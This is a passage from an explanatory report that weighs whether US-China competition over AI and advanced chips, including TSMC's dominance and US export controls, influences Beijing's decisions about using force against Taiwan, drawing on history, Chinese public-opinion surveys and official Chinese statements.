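# Does AI competition affect Beijing's decisions on Taiwan?

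## What is the dispute about AI and a war over Taiwan?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, across a strait from mainland China. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island but has never ruled it. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all the chips that run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable AI systems. Some analysts fear that this competition makes a war over the island more likely. Others answer that Beijing's choices on Taiwan depend on nationalism, the Communist Party's legitimacy, Taiwanese politics and the readiness of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They conclude that US policy on AI barely changes the risk of war.

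In a war over Taiwan, China could invade the main island, blockade it, bombard it or seize some of Taiwan's outlying islands. AI might affect China's decision about one of these options but not another.

### Taiwan's status and the American position

The dispute over Taiwan is left over from the Chinese civil war. *Taiwan* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, outlines the history. Japan held the island as a colony from 1895 until its defeat in 1945, when the Republic of China took over. The Republic, founded on the mainland in 1912, then fought the Communist Party for the mainland and lost. In 1949 the Communists established the People's Republic of China (PRC), and the defeated government retreated to Taiwan, where it still calls itself the Republic of China. Its ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), kept the island under martial law until 1987. Voters first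 chose a president directly in 1996, and since 2000 the presidency has passed three times between the KMT and the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). President Lai Ching-te of the DPP, in office since May 2024, says Taiwan is a sovereign country. The KMT wants to lower tensions by engaging with Beijing.

Washington recognised the Republic of China as the legal government of China until 1 January 1979, when it switched to Beijing. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan* explains, it takes no position of its own on the island's sovereignty. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to supply Taiwan with arms for its defence and to maintain its own capacity to resist an attack on the island. The act does not oblige the United States to fight, and for decades presidents declined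 to say whether it would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, asked President Donald Trump whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump told reporters he had replied, "I don't talk about that", in remarks carried by Good Morning America (2026). On the same trip, he told Fox News that he was not looking to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war, and he described a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he was holding back, as "a very good negotiating chip" with Beijing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress the following month that policy on Taiwan had not changed. *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calls the result an "unstrategic ambiguity". Beijing has to guess from mixed signals what Washington would do.

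### The chips and the controls on them

Nvidia, the American company behind most of the leading AI chips, designs them but hires a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make them. For the best chips, that foundry has been Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's nearest rivals, South Korea's Samsung and China's SMIC, at 7 percent and 5 percent for the first quarter.

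Those percentages understate TSMC's hold on AI because they count all contract-made chips, including simple ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* estimates that TSMC's share of the most advanced chips was around 90 percent in 2023. Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips. Generations of 7 nanometres and below brought in 74 percent of TSMC's revenue from finished wafers at the end of 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* finds that no other contract chipmaker has competitive volume at those sizes.

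TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) pointed out in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that in August 2025 those chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them into a working unit. They thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. The "silicon shield" in their title is the older idea that Taiwan's role in chipmaking protects it because an attack would do too much harm to everyone, including China.

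Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep the best of these chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. The aim is to limit China's compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The rules apply to foreign companies as well as American ones, and they bar Americans from certain roles at Chinese chip firms. A year later Washington closed loopholes and kept requiring a licence for sales anywhere in China, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

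In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best, and began to judge applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Policy tightened again on 16 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, and the new rule requires overseas data centres with customers in China to identify who is using them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The most advanced chips have remained off limits to Chinese buyers throughout.

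### Three versions of the claim

The claim that AI does not drive Beijing's decisions on Taiwan can mean three things:

- AI plays no part. Beijing would make the same choice at the same time if AI competition did not exist.
- AI is a minor factor. Chinese leaders weigh it, but it could tip only a decision that politics and military conditions had already brought close to even.
- AI plays no part yet but could. No present decision turns on it, but a change in the technology, or in what Chinese leaders believe about the technology, could bring it in.

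Which of these views is true matters a great deal for US chip policy. If AI plays no part in Beijing's decisions on Taiwan, Washington can set that policy without considering the Taiwan Strait. If AI plays no part yet but could, the safety of a given policy depends on how close Beijing is to changing its mind, which is much harder to know. Beijing's record so far is of limited help in choosing between these two views, since under both of them AI would not yet have affected its decisions.

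The camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give one of the clearer warnings that AI could lead to a war, but they too expect politics to "remain the primary factor" in Beijing's thinking. They worry about what Chinese leaders might do if they came to believe that China was falling irrevocably behind.

### Five ways AI could enter a decision

AI competition could make Beijing want Taiwan partly for TSMC's chip plants. A commentary in The Washington Times (2026) leans toward this view, arguing that control of advanced chip production would give Beijing "enormous leverage" in the AI race. Many analysts, however, doubt that the plants would run at all under Chinese control.

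TSMC's American plants could also give Beijing a reason to act sooner. Once they can supply much of what US companies need, cutting off Taiwan will do less harm to American AI. A Chinese government that wanted to slow the Americans down would therefore have to act before then. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call this a possible "shrinking window of opportunity". Political scientists use the term "preventive war" for a war that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later.

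The silicon shield deters Beijing only to the extent that a war would deprive China of something it needs. Export controls weaken that deterrent, because a country that already cannot buy TSMC's best chips has less to lose if the plants stop. Other links in the supply chain could add to China's losses. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) raise the possibility that Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, will deter the next war over Taiwan.

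AI could change what the armed forces can do. A PLA with better AI might find targets and plan operations faster than its opponents, and so rate its chances higher. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* includes a forecast that AI agents able to plan and act with little human oversight will soon give "decision advantage on the battlefield". Chip policy also matters because the PLA's systems need compute. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, regards the looser line on AI chips as the most worrying part of the Trump administration's technology policy. But American and Taiwanese forces can also use AI, so it is not obvious whose prospects improve.

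Last, AI could change the response that Beijing expects from Washington. The more American AI companies depend on Taiwan, the more a president might risk to defend it. In May, the Wall Street Journal opinion article *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) urged this reasoning on Trump, arguing that a country that wants to win the AI race cannot let its chief rival control the industry behind it. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) worries that TSMC's $250 billion investment in ten American plants will help draw the United States into a war that it should stay out of.

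These effects could make an attack on Taiwan more or less likely. Beijing would have more reason to use force if it wanted the island's chip plants or feared losing the AI race, but it would have a reason to hold back if the United States became more willing to fight for its chip supply. Evidence that AI affects Beijing's decisions would therefore not be enough to show that it makes an attack more likely on balance.

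### What Beijing wants, and when it acts

Beijing's goal of unification, meaning Taiwan under its rule, predates the AI race by decades. The 2023 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis notes that it is also older than the chip industry. In CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao argues that Beijing's interest in the island does not depend on any economic benefit, and that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington. Hsiao also reports that Chinese regulators are considering barring Chinese companies from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, to make their advanced chips. Such a ban would be odd if Beijing planned to capture TSMC.

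This is good evidence against AI as a reason to want Taiwan. It is much weaker evidence against the other four possibilities, which concern when and how Beijing acts. The PRC has held the same aim for more than 75 years and has never invaded the main island. A constant aim cannot explain why an attack would come in one year rather than another. The timing would have to depend on something that changes, such as the military balance, an election in Taipei, the expected American response or, conceivably, China's position in AI. Xi has set the goal but left the method open. According to the Congressional Research Service, his position is that China will seek unification by peaceful means first but "will never promise to renounce the use of force".

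The 2023 analysis argues that chips have no bearing on China's desire for Taiwan, and it questions whether they shield the island from attack. But it also argues that Taiwan's dominance in chipmaking "acts as a brake to hostilities" because it increases the economic damage that using force would cause. Chips can therefore affect when China might use force without being a reason it wants Taiwan. If Taiwan formally declared independence, however, the analysis predicts that China would almost certainly attack, whatever the economic damage.

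### Why the evidence is indirect

A handful of people would decide in secret whether China goes to war over Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick concede that China's opaque political system makes it hard to tell what its top leaders think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. They call it "debatable" whether Xi believes that AGI is near, and the case for a war to stop the Americans from winning the AGI race depends on that belief.

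Public statements give only partial evidence of Beijing's thinking. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against the safety risks of AI and, as a separate point, told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. It does not mention chips. This can reasonably be read as a sign that Beijing keeps AI and Taiwan separate. But the account is a selective summary for the public, and a government that regarded the chip plants as a military target would have strong reasons not to say so.

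There is also no past war to learn from, so no one can compare Chinese attacks on Taiwan during an AI race with attacks without one. Continued peace is compatible with all three versions of the claim. US policy has varied, though, which allows some comparison. Washington tightened its controls in 2022 and 2023, loosened them in January 2026 and tightened them again in November. If US AI policy affects Beijing's conduct towards Taiwan, PLA activity near the island might change around those dates. But a decision to go to war could depend on things that never affect routine patrols.

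## Why does Beijing want Taiwan?

China has settled a number of border disputes peacefully, sometimes by giving up land, yet it threatens war over Taiwan. In *Why Taiwan?* (2007), the political scientist Alan Wachman tried to explain the difference. Part of his explanation is that Chinese leaders were largely indifferent to the island before 1942. Japan had taken it in 1895. According to Klein's summary of the book (*Wachman, Why Taiwan?*, 2008), Chinese politicians and intellectuals accepted the loss for nearly half a century and stopped regarding Taiwan as part of China.

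*From Japanese Colony to Sacred Chinese Territory* (Tsang, 2020) reports that the Qing dynasty, which ruled China in 1895, paid Japan extra to keep the Liaodong peninsula, on the sea route to Beijing, but made no such effort for Taiwan. The paper also reports that from 1928 the Communist Party followed Moscow's line and supported Taiwanese independence from Japan, and that it classed Taiwanese living on the mainland as a minority nationality, alongside the Mongols and Tibetans. In the 1930s Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China meant to regain its lost territories, but that these did not include Korea, and that "the same thing applies for Taiwan".

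### How the claim hardened

The Second World War gave China a chance to recover Taiwan. Chiang Kai-shek, the Kuomintang leader who then governed China, expected Japan to lose once the United States had entered the war, and by October 1942 he wanted the island back. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to this at Cairo in November 1943. In Tsang's account, Roosevelt needed something to give Chiang after the Allies had refused him naval and air support in Burma, and strategy had little to do with the decision.

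The Communists then changed their position on Taiwan too. The Diplomat (2022) dates the change to 1942–43. Tsang dates it later, because the Party still called the Taiwanese a separate people in July 1943 and Mao first endorsed the island's return to China in April 1945.

The civil war made the claim urgent. On 15 March 1949, with victory on the mainland in sight, the Party declared for the first time that it must "liberate Taiwan". Chiang's government was turning the island into its last refuge, so the war could not end until the Communists took it. An assault on Kinmen, an island close to the mainland coast, failed that October, and Mao planned a full invasion of Taiwan for the summer of 1950. But that June, North Korea attacked South Korea, and President Harry Truman ordered the US Navy to protect Taiwan. Truman wanted to contain the Korean War, but Mao concluded that the Americans had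 stepped in to prevent unification.

Beijing's language about Taiwan grew stronger with each new setback. In 1950 Beijing called the island "an inalienable part" of China. In 1951, after a draft peace treaty with Japan left Taiwan's ownership open, Beijing announced a "sacred duty" to retake it. The *People's Daily* called Taiwan "sacred territory" in July 1954, while Chiang was seeking a defence treaty with Washington.

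### Nationalism

The Party now presents unification with Taiwan as part of what it calls the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation, its promise to restore the standing China lost in a "century of humiliation" between the First Opium War and 1949. Japan took Taiwan during that century, so on this view China's recovery is unfinished while the island remains separate. In June, a spokesperson for the Chinese government's Taiwan Affairs Office linked the island's development to both "national reunification" and rejuvenation, according to Xinhua's *Public opinion in Taiwan favors peace, exchanges* (2026).

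Nationalism makes it very hard for any Chinese leader to renounce the claim to Taiwan. It would lead most directly to war if Taiwan formally declared independence, because further patience would then look like surrender. Without such a shock, nationalism gives Beijing no particular reason to attack this year rather than in ten years.

Most of the evidence about popular nationalism comes from surveys. The best known is a nationwide survey in *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan* (Liu and Li, 2023), which asked 1,824 people about a range of policies. Fifty-five percent supported "launching a unification war to take back Taiwan entirely". Hayley Wong reported in the South China Morning Post that a third opposed it and the rest were unsure.

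Respondents judged each policy separately, according to INDSR's *Solving the Taiwan Issue* (2023), a summary from a Taiwanese defence think tank, so the 55 percent who supported full-scale war could also approve of waiting. Many evidently did. Limited warfare, coercing Taipei into talks and keeping the status quo all drew at least as much support as full-scale war, and only one respondent in a hundred rejected everything except war. Almost a quarter would accept separate governments with no unification at the end. Nationalism and peer pressure made people more likely to support the aggressive options, while worry about the toll of war and American intervention made them less likely to.

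Liu and Li did their fieldwork in 2020 and 2021. The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University have since begun a twice-yearly survey. *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports the responses of 2,506 adults surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 38 percent agreed that Taiwan "should not be unified by military force under any circumstances", and a somewhat larger share disagreed. Half thought force would only make the Taiwan issue worse, twice as many as disagreed.

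The same people were much more willing to fight if Taiwan declared independence. In that case, 81 percent would support limited operations against offshore islands such as Kinmen and Matsu, but only 32 percent would support a full-scale attack.

When asked why Taiwan matters, 80 percent of the survey's respondents chose settling a historical issue, 71 percent a shared culture, 67 percent the island's place in American efforts to contain China, and 45 percent chipmaking. This ranking supports the view that chips are a secondary reason, at least for the public. But Zeller and colleagues overstate the point when they conclude that the American idea that China wants Taiwan for its chips "could not be further from" the public's understanding, since nearly half of respondents chose chipmaking.

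*台灣正式宣布獨立？* (張, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, covers a newer wave of the survey, from April to June 2026. Opposition to force among ordinary Chinese people rose from 32 to 40 percent after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. One proposed explanation is that Trump was treating the delayed arms package for Taiwan as a bargaining chip. If so, his handling of arms sales reduced Chinese public support for force. Support for attacking the offshore islands after a declaration of independence was still 77 percent, and 59 percent would back a blockade.

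These polls may not accurately measure public opinion. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, point to China's tight control of the media and the likelihood that respondents censor themselves. The Carter Center survey drew on a commercial company's panel and filled quotas for age, sex and region, which is weaker than using a random sample. Wording and sampling can affect results more than all other factors. Taiwan Insight's *Support for Armed Unification with Taiwan among Chinese Urbanites* (2021) cites results ranging from 6 percent in 2013 to 85.1 percent in an online poll in 2016.

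Zeller has said that public attitudes to Taiwan closely match domestic propaganda, so the surveys partly measure what the government has taught people to think. The Bangkok Post noted in its account of Liu and Li's work that leaders who never face a competitive election still have reasons to stay close to public opinion. But a government that shapes opinion has some room to weaken public feeling about Taiwan as well as strengthen it.

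The polls don't suggest that the public is demanding an invasion, though the people nearest to power may be more hawkish than average. In the Carter Center survey, 54 percent of the lowest earners but a quarter of the highest agreed that force should never be used, although both groups were small. In the 2019 survey behind the Taiwan Insight article, support for armed unification was concentrated among privileged city-dwellers and people with strong national pride.

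The public's preference for limited action would not bind the leadership either. The nationalist newspaper Global Times (环球时报) questioned the latest poll's reliability in *外媒对美智库民调的个别报道是在误导台湾社会* (2026). It warned Taiwan not to mistake a wish for peace as tolerance of independence, and insisted that the form and scale of any response would depend on the facts and on decisions made at the time.

### The Party's legitimacy

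The Communist Party did not win power in an election, and it justifies its rule partly by promising unification. Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* describes the Party's legitimacy as intertwined with a "sacred mission" to bring the island in. In 1949 the connection was very direct, because most of the world still recognised Chiang's regime as the government of China. Today the connection is mainly that a Chinese leader who let Taiwan become formally independent might fear losing power, and might therefore choose a war that he expected to be ruinous.

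Taiwan's political system could be another motive. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* calls the island's democracy "a daily refutation" of the Party's claim that only it can rule Chinese people. Erickson's *Review of Alan M. Wachman's Landmark Book "Why Taiwan?"* (2015) makes a similar point against Wachman, that hardly any of China's other lost territories ever had a separate political system and none kept one for long. This might explain why Beijing treats Taiwan differently, without the need to invoke geography. But Taiwan's democracy would not explain a sudden attack, since it has existed for three decades.

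Trouble at home could also lead Beijing to use force to shore up its legitimacy. In 1958 Mao started a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Tsang, following the political scientist Thomas Christensen, argues that Mao did so to rally the country behind the Great Leap Forward, his drive for rapid industrialisation. Mao never meant to invade the main island, and he ended the crisis when he no longer needed it. The episode is a much better precedent for a limited clash than for an invasion, which no leader could end so easily.

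Critics of the legitimacy argument point out that the Party has also promised prosperity. Responsible Statecraft's *Three reasons why China can't afford to invade Taiwan* argues that the Party's legitimacy rests largely on the economy. It cites Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would cut China's GDP by 8.9 percent and American GDP by 3.3 percent, and that an invasion would cost the world about $10 trillion in its first year. On this view, the need for legitimacy is a reason to keep the peace. The National Interest article argues, however, that the Party has repeatedly put political control ahead of economic gain, in Hong Kong and in its treatment of private companies.

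Both sides can be right, but about different circumstances. As long as Taiwan does not formally declare independence, the Party can protect the economy by waiting, while still telling its people that unification is coming. A declaration would break the promise of unification, whatever happened to the economy. The Party's need for legitimacy is therefore a strong reason to expect war if Taiwan declares independence, but a weak one otherwise.

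### Xi Jinping's legacy

Xi is 73. If he wants to be remembered as the leader who unified China, his age sets a deadline even if nothing changes in Taipei or Washington. The other old motives don't set one. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, believe he does want this. They describe control of the island as a critical step towards his "China Dream", note that he has ordered the PLA to have military options ready by 2027, and predict that without much stronger deterrence Beijing will probably try to annex Taiwan this decade.

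Xi has hardened Beijing's terms for unification. *After annexation*, a study by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the offer that Vice-Premier Qian Qichen repeated in 2001: Taiwan could keep its currency, its army and its taxes, and Beijing would send no officials to the island. Official language has since moved to "complete" unification, which leaves far less room for autonomy. But the tougher terms don't show that Xi has set a date for unification. They could even mean that he expects no deal soon and sees no point in improving the offer.

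The claim that Xi Jinping wants unification for his legacy is an inference about his ambitions. The same ambition could hold him back, because a failed invasion would ruin his place in history. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed experts while Tsai Ing-wen was Taiwan's president, 80 percent thought Beijing had no coherent roadmap for unification. The experts generally expected Beijing to be willing to wait, though not forever.

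### Military geography

Wachman's answer to his puzzle was Taiwan's location. He argued that Chinese strategists see the island as a threat if a foreign power controls it and an asset if China does. Many describe it as an "unsinkable aircraft carrier" from which the United States could strike the mainland. Some want the island to keep attackers away from China's coast, while others want it as a way into the western Pacific, where China could protect its shipping routes. Collins and Erickson add that controlling Taiwan would let China command the main approaches to Japan, South Korea and the Philippines.

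Tsang accepts that Taiwan's geography matters now but denies that it mattered to Chiang or Mao. Mao planned to defend China by luring an invader deep inland, so an offshore island was of little use to him. The PLA did not adopt a strategy that required Taiwan until the 1980s, when it turned to defence at sea along the "first island chain", the line of islands that includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines.

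If Tsang is right, the island's military value grows with the PLA's ability to take and use it. This motive would lead China to attack when its commanders thought they could win, or earlier if American forces seemed about to be stationed there. The evidence for this motive comes mostly from published Chinese military writing. Wachman himself admitted, according to Klein's summary, that some Chinese strategists do not think Taiwan is central to China's rise, and that it is hard to tell whether any of the strategists' ideas reach policymakers.

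### What Chinese scholars plan for the island

Plans for ruling Taiwan might show what Beijing hopes to get from it. In August 2024, scholars at a Chinese think tank in Xiamen urged Beijing to set up a shadow Taiwan government at once. Their paper soon disappeared from China's internet. Blanchette and McGregor (2026), in *After the Invasion*, use it to introduce a debate among Chinese academics about how to run the island after a takeover. Their longer study for the Lowy Institute reviews the literature from 2019 to 2025.

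That literature is mostly about how to control Taiwan. It predicts an immediate security crackdown, then new political institutions under tighter supervision than Hong Kong's, then decades of re-education until the Taiwanese identify with the Party's China. It discusses loyalty oaths for officials, vetting teachers, and which political crimes should bar someone from office.

The Chinese government and Chinese scholars say almost nothing publicly about chips. Blanchette and McGregor found no detailed public plan for the chipmaker TSMC from either, and they see "no evidence" that Beijing wants Taiwan in order to control the company. They quote an American analyst who thinks Beijing would want Taiwan just as much if the island were "a poor, agrarian society".

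Chinese scholars still see uses for Taiwan's chip industry. Some regard TSMC and similar firms as tools for "strategic decoupling" from the United States, since whoever controls Taiwan's exports can decide who gets chips. Jin Canrong, a prominent and provocative professor at Renmin University in Beijing, has suggested that after a war the state might take over some industries, "possibly including TSMC". Collins and Erickson expect Beijing to try to capture much of Taiwan's technology intact. Even if it succeeded, the plants might not be worth anything in Chinese hands.

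The proposals for governing Taiwan barely mention chips but discuss schools and courts in detail, which is evidence against chips being a main aim. That evidence is weakened because the proposals were written under censorship and are not official policy. Blanchette and McGregor also warn that secret planning documents are, by definition, missing from the record. Even a complete plan for governing Taiwan need not explain why Beijing would choose a particular moment to seize it.

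### The aim came before the chips

In 1949 the Party vowed to take Taiwan, about 25 years before the island had a chip industry and 38 years before TSMC was founded. So neither chips nor AI can explain where that aim came from.

The Global Taiwan Institute article also argues that Xi would "almost certainly not" formally accept Taiwan's permanent separation in exchange for a reliable supply of advanced chips. That seems right, but it shows only that Beijing values Taiwan more than it values chips. A government that already wants the island, and is held back by the consequences of taking it, could be tipped into acting by something it values much less. The article accepts that a desire for secure chips could "in theory" push China to war, though it expects other factors to matter far more.

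Beijing's reasons for acting on its claim to Taiwan have changed over time. Mao started the first Taiwan Strait crisis in 1954 to try to prevent a defence treaty between Washington and Taipei, and the second in 1958 to mobilise the Chinese population. Beijing's reasons for wanting the island have also changed. Naval strategy became one only in the 1980s, about three decades after the Party first called Taiwan sacred. AI could likewise become a reason, even though the claim predates AI competition.

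## What do Chinese officials say about force, chips and AI?

China's government has published its reasons for going to war over Taiwan in a law, a white paper and its leaders' speeches. These texts are the obvious first place to check whether AI competition has become one of those reasons. But officials wrote all of them for an audience, and wrote the older ones before the AI race had properly begun.

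### The legal grounds for force

Beijing's formal conditions for using force are in the National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005), an act of China's legislature. Under Article 8, the state "shall employ non-peaceful means and other necessary measures" in any of three cases:

- "Taiwan independence" forces cause Taiwan's secession from China, "under any name or by any means".
- Major incidents occur that would entail Taiwan's secession.
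- The possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted".

None of the law's ten articles mentions chips, AI or American attempts to hold China back. The closest provisions are promises to encourage economic and scientific exchanges in peacetime and to protect the property of Taiwanese civilians and foreigners if China uses force.

The law's first two conditions are about secession. The third is much looser, because China's leaders can conclude that talks have no future even if Taipei does nothing. The law sets no deadline or test for this. It leaves the decision to the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and requires them only to report promptly to the legislature's standing committee.

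A leadership that had decided to fight because of AI could therefore justify the war under the third condition without amending the law. Article 8 limits how Beijing could explain a war, but not its reasons for starting one. The law doesn't mention AI chips, but that means very little because nobody was fighting over them in 2005.

### The white paper and the Party Congress

The fullest official statement under Xi is the State Council's 2022 white paper, *The Taiwan Question and China's "Reunification" in the New Era*. It appeared within a week of a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House. The white paper calls force "the last resort taken under compelling circumstances" and reserves it for cases where separatists or "external forces" cross Beijing's red lines.

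Chinese leaders have long claimed wider grounds for force than the law gives them. The three conditions in Article 8 do not mention external forces, but Chinese leaders had cited them before the law was written. In a note, the drafters quote a 1995 speech by Jiang Zemin, then the Party's leader, who said that China's refusal to rule out force was aimed at foreign forces conspiring to interfere and to bring about Taiwan's independence.

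How broad Beijing's grounds for force are depends on what it counts as interference. The white paper accuses "some forces in the US" of "using Taiwan to contain China", and its examples are official contacts with Taipei, arms sales, joint military provocation, help for Taiwan in gaining international standing, and bills in Congress. It doesn't list export controls or mention semiconductors or AI. It refers in passing to "industrial and supply chains", which it says would run more smoothly for Taiwan's economy after unification, and it assures other countries that unification would not harm their economic interests on the island.

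The white paper treats technology mainly as a reason for confidence. It lists China's growing "technological strength", along with its economy and armed forces, as a curb on separatists and outsiders. It says the mainland's economy grew from just over 7 times the size of Taiwan's in 1980 to more than 22 times in 2021, and it predicts that the Taiwan question will be resolved as China completes its national rejuvenation. A government that believes this has little need to hurry. The same reasoning would favour acting sooner if Chinese leaders came to think that the Americans had stopped China's rise, but the white paper does not consider that possibility.

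Two months later, Xi opened the Communist Party's 20th National Congress by repeating that China would not renounce force over Taiwan, and said this was "directed solely at interference by outside forces and the few separatists" seeking independence, according to Xinhua's *CPC to unswervingly advance cause of national reunification* (2022). He gave no economic or technological reason for using force. He did bring up AI in a military context, calling for the PLA to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", as quoted by Domino Theory. He was describing what the PLA should be able to do, and gave no reason for using those capabilities.

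Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips only nine days before Xi spoke, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November. The white paper predates both, and could hardly have mentioned a technological contest that most governments had not yet noticed. The official texts of 2026 are a much fairer test of whether Beijing links AI to Taiwan.

### The five-year plan

In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved China's economic and social plan for 2026 to 2030. Ministries and provinces take their instructions and spending priorities from five-year plans, so leaving a policy out of one is stronger evidence that the government isn't pursuing it than leaving it out of a speech. But no government would put a secret war aim in a public plan.

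The plan's Taiwan chapter repeats the pledge to fight separatism and oppose outside interference, and it calls on officials to keep the initiative in relations with the island. Its measures are mostly economic and social. They include stock-market listings for Taiwanese companies on the mainland, industrial cooperation zones, a common market across the strait, a demonstration zone for integration in Fujian province, and cooperation in schooling and health care. The chapter does not list any grounds for using force, and it does not mention chips or AI.

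Chinese officials have presented the chapter in slightly different ways. At a briefing on 18 March, Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office, described economic cooperation as the focus (Xinhua, *Mainland outlines measures to boost cross-Strait integration in next five years*, 2026). Earlier that month, Song Tao, who heads the office, used firmer language, telling the legislature's Taiwan delegation that the plan would advance the process of unification "more vigorously" (Li, *New five-year plan to advance reunification efforts*, 2026). Neither official tied unification to technology.

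The plan's defence chapters do cover AI, directing the PLA to speed up development of unmanned and "intelligent" forces and ways to counter an opponent's, and to make better use of data. They refer to defending China's sovereignty, security and development interests but do not name Taiwan. As in Xi's 2022 speech, the plan treats AI as a tool for the armed forces and discusses Taiwan elsewhere.

### Xi's warnings to Trump

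Xi made his bluntest statement of 2026 at the Beijing summit in May. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations" and said that the two countries would have "clashes and even conflicts" if it were not handled properly. The Citizen's *Xi tells Trump that mishandling of Taiwan could spark conflict* (2026) described the warning as "stark - if not unprecedented".

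Xi named Taiwanese independence as the danger, saying it was as incompatible with peace in the strait as fire is with water. He also told the Americans to use "extra caution" but did not define mishandling, a term that could in principle cover anything Washington does that involves the island. But the account contains nothing about chips or AI, and neither does the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), which covers the leaders' second day of talks.

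These accounts are a poor guide to everything the leaders discussed. Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, refers to a US–China agreement in May on the importance of AI safety measures, but the two Chinese accounts do not mention AI. The White House fact sheet issued after Xi's visit to Washington in September also left out a subject, Taiwan, which China's foreign ministry did mention in its account, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). A subject may be missing only because one government preferred not to publicise it.

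Xi's requests are more informative, because a leader who wants something from Washington has to ask for it. At the September summit he urged Trump to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence". *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes this as his first public call for Trump to change the American position. Under President Biden, US officials had said only that they "do not support" independence. Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan on the National Security Council under Biden and Trump, told Gan and Jiang that Beijing would use the new wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

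Gan and Jiang add that Xi is trying to block future arms sales. Both requests are about Taiwan's politics and defence. In these accounts, Xi neither offers calm in the strait in return for looser chip controls nor threatens trouble there if Washington tightens them.

### The Taiwan Affairs Office on chips

Taiwan Affairs Office spokespeople answered questions about chips at at least seven press briefings between June and December 2026. Their answers are the best public evidence of how Beijing connects Taiwan with AI competition, because reporters asked about the two subjects together.

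The most direct test of whether Chinese officials treat chip controls as a ground for force came on 17 June, after Bloomberg reported that Taiwan's government was considering making unauthorised exports of AI chips to the mainland a crime. Taiwan would then have been using its own criminal law to help limit China's compute, so officials who saw chip controls as a ground for force had an obvious occasion to say so.

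Chen Binhua replied that such a plan would show the DPP "recklessly pushing for economic decoupling" to win American support for secession, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). He predicted it would damage Taiwan's own chip industry. The Chinese text in 孙 (2026), *台当局拟严管AI芯片输入大陆 国台办回应*, has an angrier and more boastful tone, and describes the DPP as having lost its senses. In it, Chen claimed that Chinese AI models lead the world's open-source ecosystem, and pointed to brain–computer interfaces entering early clinical use. He finished by inviting Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland, and did not threaten force.

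Three weeks later, on 8 July, a reporter asked about TSMC's plan to put another $20 billion into its American subsidiary, which would bring the total Taipei had approved to $44 billion. Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026) reports that Chen called the investment a "token of allegiance" from the DPP to Washington. The Chinese phrase comes from the classical novel *Water Margin*, where a recruit has to kill someone before the outlaws will accept him. Chen was accusing the DPP of harming its own people to prove its loyalty to the United States.

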